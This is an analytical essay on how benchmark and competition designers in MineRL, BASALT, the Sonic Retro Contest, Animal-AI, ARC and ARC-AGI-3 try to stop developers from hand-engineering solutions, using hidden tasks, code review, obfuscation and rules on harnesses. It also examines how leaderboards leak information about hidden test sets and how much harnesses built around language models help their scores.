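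Still, this is the best result the organisers got from obfuscation. In 2019, people had manually removed actions that looked useless. In 2020, an algorithm used the demonstrations to narrow down the actions, and the same code would run on another game.

### Hierarchies keyed to the reward

The organisers did not scramble the reward, so teams could still track an agent's progress from its running total. A total of 35, for example, means that the agent has mined stone. Teams could therefore infer part of the inventory, even though they could no longer read it directly.

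HelloWorld, which came second in the 2020 final, used accumulated reward to divide each episode into stages, then trained a separate policy for each stage and a higher-level policy to choose among them. It tried at least six learning algorithms and kept whichever worked best for each stage. Rabbits, which came fifth, divided the task into ten stages by reward and trained a network to recognise the current stage from the scrambled observations. MajiManji also derived its sub-tasks from the reward.

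The rules allow a learned controller, and a network that learns to identify the current stage contains no hand-written condition about items. But a person had already noticed that the task is a fixed sequence and that the reward marks the transitions between stages. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) say in *SEIHAI*, a paper on HelloWorld's agent, that the agent takes full advantage of "the task structure". This is a weaker form of the knowledge that X3 put into the top level of its behaviour tree in the 2021 open track.

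JBR_HSE, which placed fourth in the restricted track in 2021, built a hierarchy without that knowledge. The team cut the demonstrations into segments of equal duration, trained a policy to imitate each segment, and had a reinforcement-learning agent choose among the policies. The agent scored 10.33, while HelloWorld's had scored 39.55 a year earlier. The teams differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of stages alone.

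WinOrGoHome's restricted entry, which came second, used the inventory without decoding it. The team knew that the scrambled observation included the inventory, so a large jump in the 64 numbers probably meant that the player had just gained, used or crafted something. The team gave those moments extra emphasis when training the agent to imitate the demonstrations. Kanervisto and colleagues report that the team also gave the agent its current reward as an input, to help it distinguish the stages.

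Guss and colleagues wrote that obfuscation had "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". They have some evidence that it prevented teams from doing these by hand. The organisers changed both the obfuscation and the textures between the first round and the final, yet HelloWorld's score rose from 19.84 to 39.55 and NoActionWasted's fell only from 16.48 to 12.79. An agent that depended on a hand-made decoding of the first round's obfuscation would have scored far lower in the final. The comparison isn't perfect, because teams could keep improving their methods between the rounds.

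The claim is too strong if it covers knowledge of Minecraft in general, as Guss and colleagues concede in the same paper. They write that competitors still knew which game they would face, and that this influenced how they structured their agents, for example in the choice of hierarchical methods. They suggested also training every entry on a second game, which the scrambled interface makes easy because an algorithm that accepts 64 numbers can take them from any game. Teams could also still apply what they knew about Minecraft's appearance to the images.

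Progress was still possible under the restrictions. *JueWu-MC* (2021), a paper on X3's restricted-track agent, divides the task into seven stages and compares how often X3's and HelloWorld's agents completed each stage after reaching it. Multiplying these rates shows that X3's agent got through the first five stages in about 34 percent of attempts, compared with about 8 percent for HelloWorld's. Neither agent completed the seventh. X3 competed under nearly the same rules that HelloWorld had faced, and with the scrambling in place.

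### The disqualified winner

A team called cit-ec.de won the 2020 final with 72.51 points, nearly twice HelloWorld's score. In a footnote to their report on the 2021 contest, Kanervisto and colleagues say the organisers later disqualified the original winner, "with over 70 score", for breaking the rules, but they do not say which rule. They list HelloWorld's 39.55 as the best result of 2020, and Mao and colleagues accordingly describe their agent as the winner of both rounds.

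The team's published account of its method doesn't show what the violation was. *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (2021) describes a network, the critic, that predicts from a game image how much reward will follow. A second network learns to mark the part of an image that leads the critic to predict a high reward. It cuts out the marked part and pastes it into an image with a low predicted reward, and it succeeds if the critic's prediction falls for the first image and rises for the second. It learned to outline tree trunks this way without any labelled examples. The training used only the recorded images and rewards, and it looks like the kind of general method that the organisers wanted. But Guss and colleagues' summary of the entry covers how it recognised objects and not how it chose its actions, so the violation could have involved hand-written behaviour,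 extra data, too much practice in the game, or something else.

The disqualification therefore doesn't prove that obfuscation failed, though it does show that the checking failed the first time. The organisers had planned to read the finalists' code by hand, and they had retrained every finalist's agent themselves. The winner still passed and appeared in a paper whose abstract describes the entries as "non-specific to the competition environment".

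Disqualifying the winner also changes the averages in that paper. Guss and colleagues report an average of 16.42 for the top nine teams in the final, about twice the first round's 8.13. Only seven teams scored anything, and the published figure is their total, 147.76, divided by nine. With the winner's 72.51 set to zero, the average falls to 8.36, almost the same as in the first round. The size of the next year's improvement also depends on whether the disqualified score counts. X3's winning 76.97 in 2021 is nearly double the best legal score of 2020, but less than 5 points above the disqualified one.

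The 2022 BASALT rules on AIcrowd allow the organizers to disqualify a team for cheating at any point, "Like retractions from journals". Disqualification corrects the ranking but not averages that have already been published.

### What strict rules cost

The limits on practice and computing were easy to enforce because a program can count steps and hours, but the ban on domain knowledge was harder to enforce. In 2019, Milani and colleagues found that it was the only rule that caused trouble in checking the first round, and a committee spent more hours than expected reading code for hand-written behaviour. Competitors asked many questions about what was legal, often the same ones in different places, and the organisers had no single set of answers to give them. In 2021, the organisers read the training and evaluation code in both rounds and wrote to teams when they were unsure. A team found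 to have broken the rules could appeal before the next team in line took its place.

Some of the checking was unrelated to hand-engineering. *Announcement*, a notice on the competition's forum, says that several early entries had earned rewards that should have been impossible. Old versions of the software contained a loop that gave rewards repeatedly, so the organisers decided to run the leading entries again.

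Code can be reviewed only if teams hand it over, and companies may not want to. An undated copy of the sign-up rules, which a participant posted in the forum thread *Competition rules*, allowed "closed" entries, for which teams had to reveal only an abstract. The hope was to attract industrial teams. The 2020 rules required every entry to be open, with exceptions only for pending publications.

Scores also fell, from an average of 25.84 for the top nine teams in the 2019 final to 16.42 in the 2020 final, or 8.36 without the disqualified score. Some of that drop presumably came from the loss of the readable labels. But training time was also cut from six days to four, and the pandemic seems to have reduced the number of submissions, so the drop is at best a rough upper estimate of how much the labels had helped.

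The effect on participation is less clear than the organisers suggest. Kanervisto and colleagues argue that the restrictions had narrowed the field to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning, and give these figures:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| New members of the chat server | 445 | 160 | 955 |

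In 2020, the first year with obfuscation, fewer people took part but there were twice as many teams. The next year the organisers added an open track for newcomers, and submissions more than doubled while the number of participants fell again.

### A separate track for shortcuts

The organisers responded to these drawbacks with an open track in 2021. This track also produced the large gap in scores between hand-engineered and restricted agents. Its three baseline agents were openly hand-engineered. One played a fixed sequence of actions, and the other two combined scripts with a learning algorithm. People could run them in a web browser without installing anything. The organisers closed the open track a few weeks before the first round of the restricted track ended, so that teams could switch to the restricted track.

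Kanervisto and colleagues credit the open track with the rise in activity, and several participants thanked them for making it easier to start. But the tutorials and browser versions arrived the same year. So did BASALT, which shared the chat server, though Kanervisto and colleagues say most of the server's new members came for Diamond. The figures show that participants were more active, but not that more people took part.

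The open track did not empty the restricted one. In the first round of the restricted track, 36 submissions scored above zero, the same number as in 2020. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend that other competitions also run two tracks, with larger prizes for the harder one. They also value the open track as a fairer comparison between scripts and learning, since nobody can tell how well scripts would have done in a contest that bans them.

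A separate track that allows hand-engineering may reduce the temptation to hide it. The organisers still have to police the restricted track, though, where all the borderline cases remain.

### Baselines and research prizes

Organisers can also steer teams by showing them what a good entry looks like, and the K-means baselines are the clearest example. At least four of the top nine teams in 2020 clustered the actions in a similar way, and in 2021 the organisers supplied a new baseline that combined clustering with behavioural cloning. Its notebook, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021* page, trains an agent in 10 to 15 minutes. WinOrGoHome's restricted entry was also an improved version of what NoActionWasted had built the year before.

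The organisers of BASALT's 2022 competition provided a baseline that fine-tuned VPT by behavioural cloning, but none that trained a reward model on people's preferences, which was close to the purpose of the contest. A team called KABasalt wanted to train such a model. Its main contribution ended up being the software that connected VPT to two standard libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, whose interfaces did not match. A working example from the organisers would have saved the team much of that labour and might have encouraged others to try the same approach.

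Milani and colleagues say that one of the biggest questions for a competition organiser is how to make the scoring match the competition's intent. They treat Diamond's strict rules as one answer and BASALT's research prizes as another. They describe the balance between objective scores and subjective interest as a "knob" organisers can turn.

The prizes began with Diamond in 2019, when the organisers picked two entries at opposite extremes in their use of human data. The main prize went to mc_rl, which learned entirely from demonstrations and came second overall. The runner-up was karolisram, which used no human data and came ninth. Milani and colleagues hoped the prizes would encourage teams to explore even if it lowered their scores.

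In BASALT 2022, the five advisers read descriptions of the entries and watched videos of the agents before voting, and could also look up the scores. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each and KAIROS received one. KABasalt and KAIROS had both scored slightly below the organisers' cloning baseline. GoUp, the partly scripted winner, received no votes.

Unlike BASALT's paid judges, the advisers knew how each agent worked, and they used that knowledge roughly as the organisers had hoped. UniTeam received two of their votes and also placed second, so the two kinds of success can go together. But five people's opinions are weak grounds for a ranking, and they were judging promise, since neither KABasalt's nor KAIROS's method had yet been shown to work in Minecraft.

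First place on the leaderboard still paid $2,000 more than a team would have received in research prizes for winning over all five advisers.

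## Do hidden tasks force a general solution?

To enforce strict rules, organisers have to read code and argue about what it does. Hidden tests avoid much of that work, because developers can't write a routine for a task they don't know about. Competitions that hid their tasks stopped developers from scripting each one. But in 2020 a hand-engineered program won a contest in which every test task was new, because its author knew what kind of task to expect.

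### What organisers can hide

At a minimum, organisers can hide the random seed, so that the agent faces a new world built by the same rules. They can also hide how the world looks and behaves, as MineRL's organisers did when they changed the textures and game dynamics for their finals. Beyond that, they can hide the task itself, or a whole domain, so that an agent designed for Minecraft has to use a web browser.

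BASALT's organisers hid only the seeds, which did little to hinder a script like GoUp's that builds the same way in any village. Guss and colleagues also relied on hidden seeds in the first round of MineRL Diamond in 2020.

Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* why testing a system on situations it has not met is a weak test of generality. Machine-learning researchers usually measure what he calls system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. This measure does not account for what the developer already knew and wrote into the code. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. The two are equivalent if the developer counts as part of the system.

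GoUp's programmers had never seen the test villages, but they knew the task and could foresee how one village would differ from another. Chollet calls this ability to cope with new cases of a known kind local generalisation, or robustness. A new seed hardly tests broad generalisation, which is the ability to cope with situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen.

Adding more tasks does not help much if developers know them all. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a program that Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies from intelligence tests. Designers of these tests assume that nobody has practised for them, but a programmer can work out the abstract form of the puzzles and write down the solution. The programmer, rather than the computer, has then solved the test. Chollet therefore wants test tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developers. He makes an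 exception where the whole aim is to do the task as specified, and BASALT's organisers take roughly the same position on real-world deployment.

### Matching the hidden set to the claim

How much of a benchmark to hide depends on what its designers want to conclude. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) sort AI agent benchmarks by how general an agent they are meant to test, and argue that the more general the agent, the more the hidden set should differ from the public one. They surveyed 17 benchmarks and counted how many had enough hidden.

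| What the agent is supposed to handle | What to hide | Benchmarks that hid enough |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Domains | 0 of 2 |

The count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose designers had only announced a suitable hidden set. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no such set and no stated plan for one. BASALT was not in the survey. Its organisers wanted to promote general methods of learning from people, a goal that belongs at least in the third row, but its hidden seeds fit the first row.

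Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six kinds of website. The leading agent at the time, SteP, completed 35.8 percent of the tasks, more than twice the rate of the best baseline from WebArena's designers and over ten points ahead of the next agent. It used a language model and 14 policies, which are written procedures for particular jobs. *SteP* (2023) explains that the agent's developers designed the policies by grouping the benchmark's own requests. For instance, one policy could cover several ways of asking for a search through orders.

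One policy opened a Reddit user's profile by adding "/user/" and their username to the site's address. This works until the site changes its address format. An agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task. If each call fails 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, a task with 30 calls fails about 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰).

Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse SteP's developers of cheating, because the developers set out to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance. But the leaderboard can mislead a company that uses it to find out which agent would handle its own websites. Kapoor and colleagues predict that SteP would do drastically worse on unseen websites, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

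They hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, on the grounds that designing one good test is much easier than inspecting every agent.

### A worked example

Suppose a public benchmark has ten families of tasks, all equally common. A developer writes scripts that solve eight of the families perfectly and fail at everything else. If the hidden tasks come from the same ten families, the expected score is

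0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%

which is also the public score. If half the hidden tasks come from new families, it is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0% = 40%

In general, if the scripts cover a share c of the old families and a share q of the hidden tasks is new, the expected hidden score is (1 − q)c, and it falls short of the public score by qc. A rival agent that really learns, and solves 60 percent of the tasks in any family, would compare with the scripts like this:

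| Share of hidden tasks from new families | Scripts | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

The ranking of the same two agents reverses once more than a quarter of the hidden tasks are new. Organisers who know which tasks are new can also publish separate scores for new and familiar tasks. If there are equal numbers of each, an agent that scores 80 percent on familiar tasks and 0 percent on new ones averages 40 percent, and the average alone would hide its failure on the new tasks.

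When the hidden tasks come from the same families as the public ones, a system whose behaviour was written entirely by hand shows no gap between its public and hidden scores. A close match between the two scores is therefore evidence of learning only if the hidden tasks were of a new kind.

A large gap doesn't prove hand-engineering either. A neural network that had learned only the eight families in its training data would also score 80 and then 40. An agent would show the same drop if the new families were harder. Organisers can check for a difference in difficulty by having people attempt both sets. If people do equally well on each, difficulty is a less likely explanation for the gap.

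Small sets of hidden tasks give noisy scores. If an agent's true success rate is 40 percent, its measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points on 20 tasks and 5 points on 100. Twenty tasks are enough to detect a 40-point drop, but not a 10-point drop.

The example also assumes that the scripts won't already cover a family that is new to the organisers. This assumption failed in the ARC contest.

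### New levels in a known game

In 2018 OpenAI ran the Retro Contest, in which agents played unfamiliar levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark behind it, which uses 58 levels from three Sonic games and reserves 11 for testing. The test levels mostly share their objects and textures with the training levels but are laid out differently. An agent may practise on each test level for a million steps. It earns up to 9,000 points for getting to the right-hand end and up to 1,000 more for speed.

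Nichol and colleagues also made it hard to memorise a sequence of button presses, by delaying each action by one frame with a probability of a quarter. Even so, a short baseline script called JERK, which took no input from the screen, scored 1,904, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 1,489 when trained from scratch on each level. JERK explored by a simple rule and replayed its most rewarding sequences more and more often. A version of PPO first trained on the known levels reached 3,128, and people averaged 7,438.

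JERK's author could rely on every level rewarding movement to the right, so the script needed no knowledge of any level's layout. The hidden levels made scripts for particular levels useless, but a script written for Sonic levels in general could still work. JERK happened to be weaker than the better learning methods.

For the contest's final, OpenAI had skilled designers make 11 new levels to test the ten leading teams. The winner, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, about 15 percent more than OpenAI's best baseline. Its agent was a version of the pretrained PPO that took colour images as input, could press more combinations of buttons and got a bonus for reaching scenes it had not seen before. The team also tried some ideas specific to Sonic, which did not work. The entrant aborg, who came third, found additional training levels in Sonic games for other consoles.

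OpenAI concluded that people could not cheat their way through the problem, because the winners had used general machine learning rather than competition-specific hacks. That conclusion is fair, with the qualification that choosing the button combinations still takes knowledge of the game, of a kind that MineRL's 2020 rules would have banned. That choice is much less task-specific, though, than GoUp's fixed sequence for building a wall.

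### New tasks in a known arena

The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics hid more about its tasks. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tasks were adapted from experiments that psychologists use on animals. The agent moves around a small simulated arena looking for food. In one task, the food is inside a transparent cylinder whose openings face away from the agent, so the agent has to go around the cylinder instead of straight toward the food. In another, the food rolls out of sight and the agent has to remember that it still exists. The competition had 300 tasks in 12 categories, each in three variations.

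Sixty teams had four months to develop agents. They had the simulator and could build any training arenas they liked, but never saw the test tasks. According to GoodAI, they received the category names with brief descriptions, and saw only a score per category when they tested an agent.

The organisers' hand-coded baseline added up the colours on the left and right of the image and turned towards food and away from harmful objects. It passed 57 percent of the introductory tests and 73 percent of the simple mazes, but none of the tests that required a detour or a memory of hidden food. Its overall score, weighted by category size, was about 28 percent. The competitors that beat it, the better half of the field, averaged about 35 percent. A simple rule came this close to them, even though all the tasks were hidden, because many of the tasks still rewarded walking up to food.

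*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) later ran other agents on the same tests. A hand-written agent would have come 27th out of 64, and DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, would have come 25th. Plain PPO did worse than an agent taking random actions.

The winning team, Trrrrr, used reinforcement learning, but its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, did much of the work by hand. He designed training arenas, watched how the agent behaved in them, and changed the arenas and rewards to correct its faults. For instance, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps. He could not script solutions to the hidden tests, so he had to guess what they might contain and train the agent in arenas based on those guesses.

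This was much more general than a set of scripts, but the results were modest. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) reports that the best agents scored around 40 percent partway through the contest, compared with close to 100 for people. Crosby and colleagues found that, outside the introductory tests and the mazes, even the best agents rarely solved all three variations of a task, which suggests that some of their successes were lucky.

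In a robotics contest held the same year, *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot arm first played with objects on a table without rewards, goals or human guidance, and then had to carry out previously unknown tasks. The contest had 75 subscribers and six finalists.

Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, describe the benchmark in its later form. The robot plays for 15 million steps, about 21 hours of simulated time. It then sees 50 arrangements of up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle) and has 50 seconds to reproduce each one. An object scores

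exp(−c × distance from its target)

with c set so that an error of 10 centimetres earns a quarter of a point, which means that the score halves with every 5 centimetres. At an easier level, teams could use ready-made arm movements and the exact positions of the objects.

Cartoni and colleagues report that no model had scored above chance on REAL before their own. A test on which every model scores at chance contains no useful shortcut, but it also can't rank learning methods. This gives some support to the forum participant who thought unknown tasks were too big a first step for BASALT, although BASALT's agents, unlike REAL's robots, had human guidance.

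### ARC, and search over hand-written operations

Chollet built ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put his argument into practice. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule, different for every task, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. The tasks draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, symmetry and counting, and need no language or knowledge of the world.

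In 2020 Kaggle hosted a contest on 100 hidden ARC tasks, with $20,000 in prizes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams took part. No deep-learning entry scored above 1 percent. The winner solved 20 percent of the tasks with a program that *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) describes as a brute-force search over 142 hand-written grid operations. Operations of this kind include mirroring a grid or cropping it to one shape. The program searches for a chain of operations that turns every example input grid into its output grid, then applies that chain to the test grid.

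There are about 20,000 chains of two such operations and 2.9 million chains of three, so a search can succeed only if short chains are enough. The winner had studied the public tasks and used that knowledge to choose operations from which similar puzzles could be built. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* recalls that other participants often invented their own small programming languages for ARC, and that they had to write the basic ideas in by hand whichever method they tried.

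Hiding the tasks shifted hand-engineering from whole tasks to the pieces that tasks are made of. In the worked example, a task family counted as covered only if someone had scripted it. A library of operations also covers any new family that combines operations it already contains.

Whether this was a shortcut is debatable. The program inferred each rule from the examples, as ARC requires, which no fixed script for known puzzles could have done. It was more general than anything that won BASALT. But it would be useless outside coloured grids, and the two people who tested the hidden tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. Ferré quotes the winner as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

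A lower score outside the training set doesn't prove that a method was designed around the training tasks. Ferré's own method solved 7.25 percent of the 400 training tasks, which developers may study, and 1.5 percent of the 400 evaluation tasks, which they are supposed to leave alone. Another entrant solved 7.68 percent of the training tasks and 3 percent of the hidden ones. Both drops may come from designing around the training tasks, but they could equally mean that the other sets were harder, since ARC's designers later acknowledged that difficulty probably varied between the sets.

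### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain why they replaced the original benchmark. When they pooled all the entries from 2020, they found that 49 percent of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by variations on brute-force search. They concluded that nearly half the tasks might be solvable without real abstraction. The 49 percent is an upper estimate because it counts every task that any entry solved, and no single program came near that score.

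The designers kept the format and changed the puzzles. Many of the new ones combine several rules, require steps that depend on earlier steps, or apply a rule differently depending on the context, so a search has to find a longer chain of operations. The designers treated two puzzles as redundant if they judged that one program would probably solve both. They also balanced the sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them, which means that a gap in scores between sets can't be explained by one set being much harder for people.

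Version 2 was harder than version 1 for every kind of program in early 2025, but the scores don't show that it was especially hard on hand-engineering. The 2020 winner's program, a hand-written search, solved 17.0 percent of a hidden set from version 1 and 1.6 percent of one from version 2. OpenAI's o3 model dropped from 53.0 to 3.0 percent, and the winning entry of 2024, which was based on a neural network, dropped from 56.0 to 2.5 percent. The hand-written search lost the smallest proportion of its score, but Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5 percent as noise, and 1.6 percent of 120 tasks is about two puzzles.

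Search over hand-written libraries dominated ARC for about three years after the 2020 contest, until learning overtook it. In 2024 the leading prize-winner reached 53.5 percent on the hidden tasks of version 1 with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best commercial model had passed 96 percent by early 2026. This is the pattern Sutton predicts in his essay, and it appeared on tasks that no developer had seen.

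But the learners had also practised, in a sense. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest, NVARC, scored 24 percent on version 2 and trained heavily on synthetic puzzles. A large company can go much further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results, millions of times over. Once the training puzzles cover the style densely enough, a hidden puzzle is new only in its details. Makoviichuk's training arenas served the same purpose on a small scale.

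Chollet and colleagues believe that this has happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose. They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred to the colours by ARC's own numbering, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that, which Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones.

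### Leaks through the leaderboard

A hidden test set becomes less useful as people submit to it, because the scores reveal information about the tasks even if nobody sees them. In the 2020 ARC contest, participants guessed what the hidden tasks might involve and submitted code based on their guesses. If the score rose, they knew that at least one hidden task needed that code. Weights & Biases points out that even people who aren't trying to probe the test end up using this information, because anyone with a limit on running time will remove code that doesn't raise the score.

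A score on 100 tasks can take 101 values, so it reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of information. It actually reveals much less, since most submissions score about the same as the one before. But the organisers used the same 100 tasks in all four competitions from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that they disclosed 10,000 scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run such contests, cites work by Blum and Hardt showing that developers can use repeated scores to overfit to a hidden set without seeing any of it.

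Kaggle's usual defence is to split the hidden set. Competitors see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final result. OpenAI did something similar in the Retro Contest by using completely different levels for the final. Leaks were a serious risk because the 229 teams made about 20 submissions each, and after each one they received a score and a video of their agent playing the hidden level. The ranking changed only a little in the final, so the leading teams had apparently not gained much from the leaderboard levels, or had all gained about equally.

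Fresh tasks are the more thorough remedy, but they cost money. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in 2025. They paid people $115 to $150 for each of 515 testing sessions, or about $59,000 to $77,000, plus $5 for every task solved. That is several times the prize money of the 2020 contest, not counting the time spent writing the puzzles.

### Tasks taught by people

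An ARC puzzle includes the examples needed to learn it, and a computer can score the answers. A hidden task for BASALT would need people to demonstrate it and to judge the attempts.

Demonstrations may take less work than judging. BASALT's published recordings total about 90 hours per task, and MineRL's 60 million frames total more than 800 hours, but KAIROS used at most 80 demonstrations of each task, which take less than seven hours to play at five minutes each. In 2022 the organisers collected about 760 usable comparisons per task, so four hidden tasks would need about 3,000 more.

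Live feedback is harder to arrange. An agent that learns by asking people to compare its attempts would need somebody to answer while it trains on the hidden task. Its developers could not answer without learning what the task is, so the organisers would have to supply other people. Under BASALT's limit of ten hours for four tasks, ten finalists would need 100 hours of answers. The people answering would also need to be about equally skilled. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when people help an agent during a test, the result depends partly on their skill.

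The scoring would also need to change, because TrueSkill ratings are relative and the difference between an agent's ratings on a public task and a hidden one is meaningless. Organisers could instead count completed attempts, as Ryu and colleagues did, or include human players on every task and measure how far each agent falls short of them.

If organisers solved all this, GoUp's script for houses would be useless on the hidden tasks. The experience with ARC suggests that teams would instead write a library of Minecraft routines, such as leading an animal, laying a row of blocks or climbing to a viewpoint, and a program that uses the demonstrations to decide which routines to run. Such an agent might well win at first. It would also be closer to what BASALT's organisers wanted, since it would have to learn from people what to do, even if the routines for doing it were hand-written. How well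 those routines worked would depend on how well the team had guessed the range of tasks, and organisers could test that by including some tasks that need a skill no team is likely to have thought of.

Contest organisers could announce four tasks and hide four others that human players find about equally difficult. The announced tasks would give weak learners something to score on, which REAL's entrants lacked. Each team's drop in score from the announced tasks to the hidden ones would show how much it had relied on knowing the tasks in advance.

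## Where does hand-engineering enter when the agent is a language model?

GoUp's programmers wrote out each step of building a wall. A language model can already read a task description, make a plan and write code, so its developers have less to script. But the model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act in a game or on a website. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A developer can put as much knowledge of a task into a harness as GoUp's programmers put into their scripts.

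Suppose someone entered a language model in BASALT's animal-pen task. The prompt could include advice on strategy, such as building the pen before fetching the animals. A tool could place all the fences with one command, so that the model only had to choose the spot. Another program could read the screen and list nearby animals and their distances for the model. The control code could also make the model find flat ground, build the pen and fetch the animals in that order. With all of this in place, the agent would be much like GoUp's, with a language model instead of the image classifiers.

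A harness also does work that isn't specific to any task, such as showing the model its earlier messages or running the code it writes. Developers disagree about how much of this a fair test should include.

The best-documented disagreement is over ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The agent has to work out an unfamiliar game by playing it, with no demonstrations, comparisons or description of the goal, so the benchmark does not test learning from people. But its designers had to decide how much help from developers to allow, and they have published their reasons and the scores under different rules.

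### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. In one game that Fox and colleagues describe, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player must plan runs so that the ghosts hold switches open.

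The score rewards learning a game in few actions. For each level an agent completes, it earns

min((h/a)², 1.15)

where a is the number of actions it took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed that level the first time they played. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Thinking, running code and taking notes are free, because only moves in the game count. A score of 100 percent is well above ordinary human play, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

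*ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark with 25 public games and 110 private games of a different kind. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and half are for an annual Kaggle competition. When the benchmark came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

### Why the official ranking excludes purpose-built harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark. In its paper, the foundation distinguishes two ways for developers to raise a score without improving the model's ability to handle new problems. The first is to build in knowledge of particular games they have seen. An extreme case is a harness the foundation released, which replays human moves and scores 100 percent on the public games. The second is to build in knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are generally like, by writing strategies, choosing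 suitable tools or training a model on imitation games.

The foundation gave every model on the official ranking the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure how models handle problems that are new to their developers as well. The prompt said that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Results from other harnesses go on a community leaderboard, where most scores come from the public games and the foundation does not normally verify them.

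The paper supports the policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which they had not been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one made at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the benefits of such harnesses do not carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

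News reports repeated this conclusion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1 percent as a score on a known game and the 0 percent as a score on an unfamiliar one. But TR87, the game described as known, is not one of the three that the researchers worked with, so both games were apparently new to them. The experiment shows that a harness can take the same model from complete failure to near-perfect play, or make no difference. It is poor evidence that harnesses help only on games their developers have seen, because the TR87 result suggests that they can also help on new ones.

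Later results also count against the foundation's conclusion. By the end of 2026, competitors' purpose-built systems were scoring above 70 percent on private games. The models in those systems had improved too, so the harnesses aren't the only reason for the high scores, but they clearly worked on games their developers had never seen.

There is a better reason for the policy than the experiment. If a developer spends months adapting a harness to this kind of game, the score reflects the developer's work as well as the model's ability, even if the harness works on every private game. The winning score in the 2020 ARC contest likewise reflected the work of writing operations by hand.

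### OpenAI's objection

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the private games used for commercial models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the score was low partly because of the official harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes out reasoning, hidden from the user, before it replies. OpenAI trains its models to keep this reasoning in the conversation, but the official harness discarded it after every action. The model still had its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but without the earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again each turn.

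The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 of them.

OpenAI changed two general settings. It kept the model's private reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Some accounts compare the 38.3 percent with an earlier 7.8 percent, which exaggerates the improvement because the 7.8 percent came from different games.

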